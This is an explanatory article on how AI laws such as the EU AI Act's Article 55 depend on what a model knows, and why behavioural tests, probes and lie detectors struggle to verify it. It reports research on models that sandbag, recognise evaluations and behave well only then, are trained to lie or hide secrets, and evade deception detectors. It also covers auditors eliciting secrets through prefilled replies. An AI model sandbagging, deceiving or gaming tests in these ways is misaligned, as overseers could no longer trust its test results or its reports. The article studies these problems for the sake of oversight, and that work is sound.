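# AI laws that depend on what a model knows, and the lack of agreed tests for it

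## What it means for a model to have knowledge and to use it

Several recent laws depend on what an AI model knows. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and to find and reduce the "systemic" risks they pose, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. If a developer reported that its model lacked the knowledge for this, an official checking the report would have to establish whether the model has learned a workable method, whether a determined user could get the method out of it, and whether its failure to produce the method in tests is due to ignorance or something else. There is no agreed procedure for answering these questions.

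Questions about what a model knows arise well beyond weapons. Copyright disputes can depend on whether a model contains a book, data protection complaints on whether it contains facts about a person, and procurement rules on whether it says what it holds to be true. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) count seventeen instruments that at least thirteen jurisdictions enacted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026. They argue that such rules increasingly call for evidence that the usual tests cannot supply, such as evidence of a limit on catastrophic capability. How far they are right depends on what one means by knowledge and by a test.

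A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a long calculation that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random and stay fixed after training. During training, the developer's software runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. What the model learned remains in the weights even if the developer then deletes the text, but the weights contain no entry for Paris or anthrax that an inspector could read. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that this knowledge is hard to measure and extract.

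### Stored, recalled and stated

A model's stored knowledge, its recall and its statements are three different things. Stored knowledge is a fact or text that the weights hold, whether or not the model can produce it on request. Recall is the model's ability to produce it when asked, across different wordings of the question. What the model states may differ from what it can recall, since it may decline to give a fact or give a false answer instead. Legal arguments tend to use "knows" or "contains" without distinguishing among the three.

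Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned the gap between storage and recall into something a tester can count. They took facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities, and wrote several questions about each fact. For every question they collected eight answers from the model, had a second model mark them, and computed a grade:

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

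They say a model "encodes" (stores) a fact if the grade exceeds one half in at least one context that resembles the text from which the model probably learned it. They try two such contexts: the original passage, cut off just before the answer for the model to continue, and the same passage with a question in place of its last sentence. They say a model knows the fact only if the grade exceeds one half on each of four questions, which ask about the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each direction. The two standards differ deliberately, because one faithful reproduction is enough to show that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but a model that knows the fact should still be able to answer when the wording changes.

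Their example is the first gig of the band Oasis, at the Boardwalk club. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is given a passage about the band that breaks off before the club's name, and it supplies "the Boardwalk" seven times out of eight. Its grade is 0.875, so it stores the fact. Asked where Oasis played their first gig, it answers correctly eight times out of eight in one phrasing and seven in another. Asked the reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it answers "Oasis" only twice in eight attempts in one phrasing and three times in the other. Two of these four grades fall below one half, so the model does not know the fact. An ordinary accuracy test that used the reversed question would have recorded an error and suggested that the information was missing. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models stored nearly all the facts in their sample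 but failed to recall many of them.

When Calderon and colleagues measure what a model has stored, they switch off its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, because a model that reasons may work out a fact it never stored. The difference between storing a fact and working it out hardly matters for a rule about weapons, since a method the model derives is as dangerous as one it remembers, but it could decide a case under a rule about copies of a book.

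The definitions also depend on what a model states, so they assume it is trying to answer correctly. The markers put refusals and other unattempted answers in a separate category, which does not count towards the grade. A model that refused every question about a fact would therefore get no grade for that fact, and a model that deliberately gave wrong answers would appear not to know it.

Other researchers define knowledge differently, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. *KScope* (2025) examines which answers a model favours and assigns one of five statuses based on their consistency and correctness. A model that settles on one wrong answer has "consistent wrong knowledge", while one that favours no answer over the others has no knowledge. This classification would suit a truthfulness rule better than a simple pass mark, because it distinguishes a model with a firm false belief from one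 with no view.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) doubt that a model stores each fact in one place. If it did, then once it could retrieve a fact for one type of question, it should also be able to retrieve it for other types it could already handle. They followed a seven-billion-parameter model through its training, using formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model still failed to retrieve the fact in the second format when it should have been able to if the fact were stored in one place. So whether a model knows a fact may have no answer until someone specifies how the question is asked, and a statute that doesn't specify this leaves the matter unsettled.

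### Two ways of testing

All the tests so far, apart from some of Elhelo and colleagues' work, are behavioural, meaning that the tester sends in text and looks only at the output. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run a behavioural test. An internal test examines the model's weights, or its internal activity while it runs. A common kind is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on that activity to detect a property, such as whether a statement is a lie.

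Elhelo and colleagues also ran an internal test, searching inside a model for small groups of components that each carry one fact in one question format, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, asked as an open question. They accepted a group only if switching it off ruined the answer but left other facts, and the same fact in other formats, intact. The answer also had to return when they blanked out "France" in the question and restored only that group's activity from an earlier run. In one model, on facts about the official languages of countries, switching off the groups cut accuracy by between 29% and 89% on the targeted fact and format, and by no more than 8% anywhere else.

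No behavioural test could have located anything in this way. But Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most internal methods need the weights and the internal activity, and the owners of the most powerful models usually withhold both. Seth and Sankarapu rank the access an outside checker might have, from behaviour alone, through documentation and partial access, to full access to the weights and beyond. They find that independent checkers mostly work near the bottom of that scale, though the laws seem to presume more access.

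Access to a model's internals would not settle what it knows, either. Calderon and colleagues regard it as an open question whether internal methods reliably show that a model stores a fact. A probe also cannot distinguish between two internal states that produce the same probe output.

### Presence and absence

A presence claim is a claim that a model has some knowledge, ability or tendency, such as "This model can explain how to culture the pathogen." To claim that the model lacks it is to make an absence claim. A statute may demand either, but the evidence for them is very different.

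A single success proves, or nearly proves, that a model has an ability. The tester should repeat it, in case the first was a lucky guess or a marking error. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

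A failure is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. The tester may also have asked badly, since elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, varies greatly in skill and budget. More effort helps with bad questions but much less with sandbagging, for a reason that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sets out formally. A system that draws fine distinctions can always ignore some of them and answer as a cruder system would, but a cruder system cannot respond differently to two things it cannot tell apart. Tests can therefore expose a shortfall and establish a minimum, but they cannot establish a maximum for a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. The result concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task requires but which does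 not guarantee success. It also assumes that the stronger model can carry out the imitation, which is plausible, since Mahran cites work in which researchers trained models to approximate a weaker model's ability profile.

If one model never learned how to make a weapon, and another learned it but answers every question exactly as the first would, their transcripts are identical. Seth and Sankarapu observe that a test that uses only transcripts cannot tell such models apart.

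Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put the general point in one line of algebra. They had people in mind, such as a job applicant whose employer reads "lack of diligence" into a statistical forecast, but nothing in the algebra requires the hidden trait to belong to a person. Let o stand for what the tester observes and z for what stays hidden, here whether the model has the knowledge. Then

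p_q(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The term p(o) is the probability of the observations, and q(z | o) is a theory of how likely each hidden state is, given those observations. Summing over the hidden states gives the same p(o) under any such theory. Suppose a clean test record has a probability of 0.6. An optimist thinks a model with a clean record has the dangerous knowledge 1% of the time, which splits the 0.6 into 0.006 with the knowledge and 0.594 without it. A pessimist thinks the figure is 90%, which splits it into 0.54 and 0.06. Both pairs add up to 0.6, so both theories match p(o) exactly. Ten thousand more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of p(o) but would not show which theory is right, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

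Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds only as long as nothing restricts q. If the tester can justify assuming, for example, that a model with the knowledge would reveal it at least once in a hundred attempts, then a long clean record does count against the pessimist. Other kinds of evidence, such as an internal test, can do the same. A claim that a model lacks knowledge therefore depends mostly on the assumption behind it, and Mukundan and colleagues would have institutions defend their assumptions in a written "validity case". The most important assumption here, which Mahran identifies, is that the model cooperated. Developers make it when they argue from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability.

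Behavioural tests are still useful. Even Seth and Sankarapu, who criticise them strongly, accept that they are enough to show that a capability is present and to bound bias or robustness. They object to using the tests to claim that a hidden property, such as deception, is absent.

### What a thousand clean trials are worth

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions and it complies with none. If the trials are independent and the model's true rate of compliance is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.003. A model with a rate above about 0.3% would comply at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than that. Medical researchers get the same figure by dividing three by the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the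 harms of treatments, gives this shortcut and warns that observing zero events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

A failure rate below 0.3% could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. How strongly a clean record supports a low failure rate also depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculated this for a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set called AdvBench. When the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly fourteen. When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is about 1.3. A modest test can therefore be strong evidence about common harms, and Kaur objects with some justice to critics who dismiss such tests altogether. For very rare harms, which may include help with weapons, a test of any affordable size provides almost no evidence.

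The calculation also bounds only what the model states in reply to requests like those in the test, not what its weights hold. It applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test, which the arithmetic cannot confirm. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could fail on one in five real requests and still pass all thousand test requests every time. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which summarises an international scientific review.

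Before that doubt arises, a reader needs to know what trials a reported zero is based on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results that developers had published. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's came from separate tasks, with thirty attempts allowed at each. In Google's report on a Gemini model, the number of attempts allowed ranged from five to thirty, depending on difficulty. None of these totals can directly replace the 1,000 in the calculation above, which requires independent trials of the same kind.

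## What current tests can show about a model's knowledge

A model can store a fact and almost never produce it, even when it is trying to answer, so a thousand independent trials may still miss the fact. Researchers have found that this is common, which means officials cannot rely on questioning to find out what a model knows, even if it answers honestly. Researchers have also built tools that search for facts a model does not state and for statements it makes but holds to be false, and they have measured the error rates of some of these tools.

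### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues applied their definitions of storing and knowing a fact to 2,150 facts and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They started with 10,000 Wikipedia pages. A Gemini model picked facts that a reader could not easily guess and that would not change over time, wrote questions about them, and used web search to discard any fact if even one of its questions had more than one good answer. They added four multiple-choice questions to the storage and recall questions for each remaining fact. The models answered every question with and without a chain of thought, producing more than four million answers.

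GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% of them without a chain of thought (the detailed results give 26–34%) and 11–12% with one. So when such a model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has most likely stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

Small models, by contrast, fail mostly because they have not stored the facts. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with one billion weights, had not stored 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, lacked only 23%. Larger models stored more facts but more often failed to recall the ones they had stored, and these failures peaked at 40% without a chain of thought.

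Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%), but it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its stored facts when the question reversed the direction of the source text (74%) than when it kept the same direction (82.9%). Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

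With multiple-choice questions, the models could pick out answers that they could not produce themselves. In this form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

In models optimised for reasoning, letting the model reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but did not directly know. For facts the model had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps the model find a stored fact and seldom works out a new one. That is plausible for these questions, since saying where Oasis first played, for example, does not require a chain of deductions. However, a model that had stored more related facts would also be better placed to deduce the answer.

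Testers find more knowledge when they let the model reason or offer it a choice of answers than when they ask directly, and they find still more when they supply the original passage. But offering choices requires knowing the right answer, and supplying the passage requires having it. An official checking whether a model has learned an unpublished or obscure method may have neither the answer nor the passage.

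The 95–98% figure also applies only to the kind of fact in the sample. Even obscure Wikipedia pages state facts clearly, in a source that developers favour for training, and each fact in the study takes one step to state. A laboratory technique scattered across a dozen specialist papers is different, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of text. They used one Gemini model both to write the questions and to mark the answers, which is less worrying than it looks because GPT-5, when also used as a marker, agreed with Gemini 98.2% of the time.

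### Recognising an answer the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts without relying on the model to say them. They treat knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they collect candidate answers, give each a score, and compute

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

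The result depends on where the score comes from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability that it would write the answer or reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe, which reads the activity inside the model as it processes the question and answer together. If the probe ranks answers better than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has "hidden knowledge".

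One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. The candidates included two acceptable answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, three of them versions of BMW. Pairing each acceptable answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put the acceptable answer first in only three pairs. "BMW" was far ahead with a probability of 0.761, and "Volvo Buses" came last. Asking the model to judge each answer got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight right.

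The study used about 1,700 such questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. It tested three open models with between seven and nine billion weights, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. On average, K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 40% higher for the probe, though the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These differences are relative, so the average does not mean that 40% of the facts in a model are hidden. If external scores ranked half of the pairs correctly, for example, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.

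Repeated questioning can miss information that a probe detects inside a model. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure falls to 7.2% when the count includes only questions where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. By the rule of three from the previous section, a thousand failures show that a model produces the right answer less than about 0.3% of the time. They don't rule out that something inside the model distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones, as the probe found in these cases.

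Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions and took steps to keep the test facts out of the training data, which makes it less likely that the probe learned the facts itself. They also had it choose among answers to the same question, which is harder to do by only detecting that the model is unsure. The probe still detects something closer to recognition than to recall, because someone has to supply the right answer before the probe can rank it.

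Calderon and colleagues doubt that such knowledge is accessible only through the model's internals. They suggest that the model may have stored these facts in a form it can recall in some contexts but not others, so that the right prompt would bring them out. Three researchers worked on both papers, and the later paper presents its view as a complement to the earlier one. The difference still matters to a regulator, because testers need better questions if the right prompt is enough, but otherwise need access to the model's internals, which developers seldom give.

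The experiments do not settle this. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording for each question and never gave the model the passage from which it might have learned the answer, so all thousand attempts at a question used the same prompt. Calderon and colleagues varied the context but did not use a probe. An obvious next step would be to repeat the 9% of questions that the model never answered correctly, this time with the original passage. For now, the external scores are weak evidence for Calderon's reading. In all three models, asking whether a proposed answer was true revealed more knowledge than the model's own answers did, and in Llama this change removed most of the gap. No one has shown that the 40% gap, measured on small models, holds for much larger ones, which Gekhman and colleagues did not test because of the cost.

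### Facts that a model withholds

None of these models had been trained to conceal the facts in question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows a coded instruction without revealing its contents. The third answers every question as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but when asked directly, says it has no information about the user's gender.

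The auditor was a smaller language model. It received the output of one investigative technique at a time and had to name the secret. It had one guess each for the word and the gender, and five for the coded instruction.

The best techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the auditor had the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy applied mainly to its own side of the conversation. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and on the user's gender, although guessing would have been right about gender half the time. Almost every technique failed on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. Asking in another language helped, because the training had so strongly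 suppressed that one English word.

Techniques that read the model's internal activity also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activity at that moment may contain no trace of it. This problem applies to internal tests in general. The weights hold the fact all the time, but most internal tests read the activity during a single run, so their results depend on the question, as they do in a behavioural test.

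The researchers also had to correct an earlier draft, in which the internal techniques had worked remarkably well on the secret word. Training on almost nothing but the secret had shifted the model's activity towards it all the time. When they mixed in ordinary conversations, most of the advantage disappeared.

These results are somewhat encouraging for an inspector because they show that simple methods can uncover knowledge a model denies having. But Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, each model had learned its secret in a single round of training, and a patient human might have extracted it through conversation alone. They also classify having the model write the user's message as non-standard access, which an outside tester may not have. Hidden abilities have proved harder to find than these hidden facts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an exercise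 that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones.

### Lie detectors and rare lies

Judging whether a given statement is a lie is a different task from naming a secret. Officials would need a way to do this if they wanted to enforce a rule that requires a model to say what it holds to be true, or to rely on a model's answers about itself. Most researchers in this field count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. "Believes" here means that the model treats something as true when it reasons or acts.

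In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a well-known deception detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed factual statements under instructions either to be honest or to deceive, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe scores each word of a new answer, averages the scores, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

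Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, tried to reproduce this result in *Did you lie?* and found that the published code set the threshold incorrectly. The threshold should have been the level that only 1% of ordinary answers exceeded, which requires one average score per answer. The code instead pooled the scores of individual words from all the answers. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

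Even 73.2% may sound useful, but what an alarm is worth depends on how common lies are. Suppose that a model makes 100,000 statements and that one in every 1,000 is a lie:

- Of the 100 lies, the detector catches about 73.
- Of the 99,900 honest statements, it flags 1%, or 999.
- It therefore raises about 1,072 alarms, of which 73, or about 7%, are right.

An investigator would have to check about fourteen or fifteen alarms to find each lie. Restoring the original 96% would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 9%, because false alarms would still far outnumber correct ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.07%, roughly one-fourteenth of its current rate. If one statement in ten were a lie, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector could therefore be quite useful for reviewing the answers of a model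 already under suspicion, but nearly useless as the sole basis for accusing a model that seldom lies.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence that a statement is not a lie, though weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, the detector misses 27 lies among the nearly 99,000 statements that raise no alarm, so the chance that such a statement is a lie falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,700. Asking the same question again may not lower that chance further. If the probe misses a lie because it was not trained on that kind of lie, it will probably miss the next one too.

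### The need to know what the model believes

These calculations hold only if 73.2% is the right detection rate for the lies that matter. To measure a detection rate, researchers need statements that they know to be lies. A statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so researchers must already know what the model believes, which is what they built the detector to find out.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think that the field lacks the examples it needs to test such detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, but they argue that much the same problem arises for the simpler notion of a lie.

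Some false statements are closer to a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may do this without representing anything about what Alice will come to believe, much as an opossum plays dead. It might even have learned that her name changes which answer is correct. A detector's performance on these answers therefore may not show whether it would catch a model that was following a plan to mislead its developers.

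Role-play is harder to classify. MASK, a widely used test of honesty in models, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novel would. MASK would count the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and when they asked it who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that is knowingly playing a role may not be lying, just as an actor who delivers a false line on stage is not lying to the audience. This matters for the corrected 73.2%, which comes from role-playing scenarios.

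A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when given strong evidence or unusually forceful prompts. They think the prompt had changed its belief about what it was. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a researcher who compared it with the model's usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

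This ambiguity also affects tests about weapons. In one set of prompts, the user asks a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject, says that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter reply. If a model that normally answers the question correctly gets it wrong, researchers can count the answer as a lie told to prevent harm. But Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user, so it is doubtful that these answers were meant to deceive.

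The answer key for WMDP, a standard set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge, is in doubt. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals review the questions and spot-checked its work by hand. They suspect that the key gives a wrong or ambiguous answer for roughly a third of them. In a published set of supposed lies built from WMDP, their checker disagreed with the key on 34% of the items. Where the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly could be recorded as lying or ignorant.

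Smith and colleagues see some value in using the chain of thought to determine what a model believes. If a model writes in its reasoning that it is about to mislead the user, few would dispute labeling its response deceptive. But the method labels deception as honest whenever it leaves no trace in the reasoning. A detector that caught only deception written out in the reasoning would therefore get a perfect score, and the test wouldn't show whether it could catch any other kind.

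### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues try to work within that constraint. They first reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found that none of the openly available ones came with strong enough evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. The ordinary version wrongly answered yes to four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, including whether it had a hidden objective, so an admission from such a model is little better as evidence than a denial.

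Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own to lie, starting from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. Some have a fixed belief about the user's gender, like the models of Cywiński and colleagues. Others invent academic citations when the subject is AI safety, flatter anyone who seems to work at Anthropic, or underperform on mathematics questions in English. When asked directly, each model denies what it does, but its reasoning acknowledges it. They kept only the answers in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

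They had also trained the models on examples of reasoning, so the models could have been reciting it. To check, they tested two of the beliefs in situations unlike those in training. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The model that believed the user was a woman wrote the feminine form, *contente*, though when asked it denied knowing the user's gender. Across such tasks, the gender models built on the older Qwen model acted on their belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. In the same tests, the model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to take the user for a woman assumed a man 23% of the time, so it may have learned the belief less firmly than Cywiński and colleagues thought.

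Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on these models and on 31 others that they simply instructed to lie about trivia. The first is the corrected probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, known as the Apollo probe. The second is a new probe that reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?" In the third, the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each statement, and the detector checks its replies for a pattern associated with lying. The fourth is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole exchange, including the chain of thought, and judges whether the model lied.

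They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly leaves unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives medians for the first three detectors and, for the judge's score on instructed lies, the results for the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
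| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal activity during a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge | Chain of thought and answer | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

Detection of instructed lies improved as the models became more capable. On models trained to lie, however, two of the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning did about as well as chance. If the Apollo probe's false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies. In the earlier example, one alarm in 200 would then be right.

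Part of the fall may come from a badly placed threshold. The study also measured the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest statement, which does not depend on a threshold. For the Apollo probe this fell from 0.91 to 0.75, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe could still partly separate lies from honest statements, but the threshold that suited ordinary text was wrong for these lies. This helps little in practice, because choosing a better threshold would require known lies from the model being tested.

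The detectors also fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a Qwen model to keep the secret about gender, without training it to do so, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still did badly, so the style of lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this instructed version, which suggests that training had weakened the signal the probe relies on.

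The judge scored much higher, at 0.82, but the test favoured it. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that showed in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. They also did not tell the models to conceal anything in their reasoning. The judge has little evidence to use when a model writes no reasoning. It scored 0.53 even on instructed lies with Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write reasoning by default.

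This is the same circularity, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states already requires some way of detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method has exposed, and those may well be easier to detect. The study is also limited because all 13 lying models descend from two closely related models, went through the same kind of training, and were not trained to evade the detectors. A capable model might also recognise that someone is testing a lie detector and make its lies easy to catch during the test.

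Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for such tools. They think it remains plausible that a detector could serve as one of several aids for auditors, who could follow up its alarms by other means. The second use is to support a confident claim about what a model believes, for example that there is at most a 5% chance that it believes it has some particular goal. They consider this well beyond current methods. Laws that require proof that a model is not concealing anything require this second kind of claim.

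### Words that a model is ready to say

A technique from July 2026 does without labelled lies altogether. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set out to read which words a model is disposed to say at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to say them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activity left by the one before. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in its activity alters the activity in the final layer, from which the model's next word follows:

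J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

The average covers a thousand ordinary texts and includes effects on later words as well as the next one. Using many texts matters because, in any single text, a piece of activity might lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. To read a new piece of activity, the researchers multiply it by J, then apply the model's usual step for turning its final activity into words. The result is a ranked list of words, which they call a reading through the "Jacobian lens".

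Most of the paper's examples come from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" while a model was undergoing a safety evaluation. When the researchers removed that part of the activity, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This may be the paper's most useful result for anyone relying on a clean test record, because it offers a way to check whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

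There is also evidence that the activity behind these words affects what the model does. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it was processing a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so the lens had found what the model used to answer questions about the language, but not what it used to write in it.

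The same separation limits what the lens can show about a model's knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Using it requires access to the model's weights. The developer of the main model studied also did the research, although in the commentary Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open model.

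Anthropic reports in its summary of the research that the activity the lens reads plays no part in recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented Claude from using this activity, the model lost its capacity for more complex reasoning but otherwise conversed normally. A model can therefore state a fact that never appears in the lens, so the absence of a dangerous fact from a reading is not evidence that the model lacks it.

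## The European Union's testing duties for the largest general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced models to test them, and a voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to guard against sandbagging in those tests. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to check the tests and fine companies that do not comply. The testing duty is a state-of-the-art clause, which requires the best methods available at the time without naming them. Its effect therefore depends largely on who decides which methods are best and how good those methods are.

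### Which models the duties cover

The duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, gives two ways a model can qualify. A model qualifies if technical tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent.

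The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text, so a model with 200 billion weights would pass this threshold after about 8.3 trillion fragments. An inspector can check the number of operations against the developer's records without testing what the model knows.

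A developer can still contest the presumption that a model presents systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Low test scores help the developer make this case. If it succeeds, the developer is also freed from the duty to test the model thoroughly.

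### What Article 55 requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the official text, lists four duties for providers, the Act's term for companies that put a model on the market. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. The evaluation must be done "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

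The Act names no such protocol. It provides for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requests from a standards body, and lets providers rely on a code of practice until one is published. Providers who follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. In December 2026, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still described the choice as signing the Code of Practice or complying with its chapters in another way, which suggests that no standard had replaced the code.

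One published standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, such as sufficient technical access. It does not specify which questions evaluators should ask a model about pathogens. Some question sets are widely used, but that does not make them standardised protocols.

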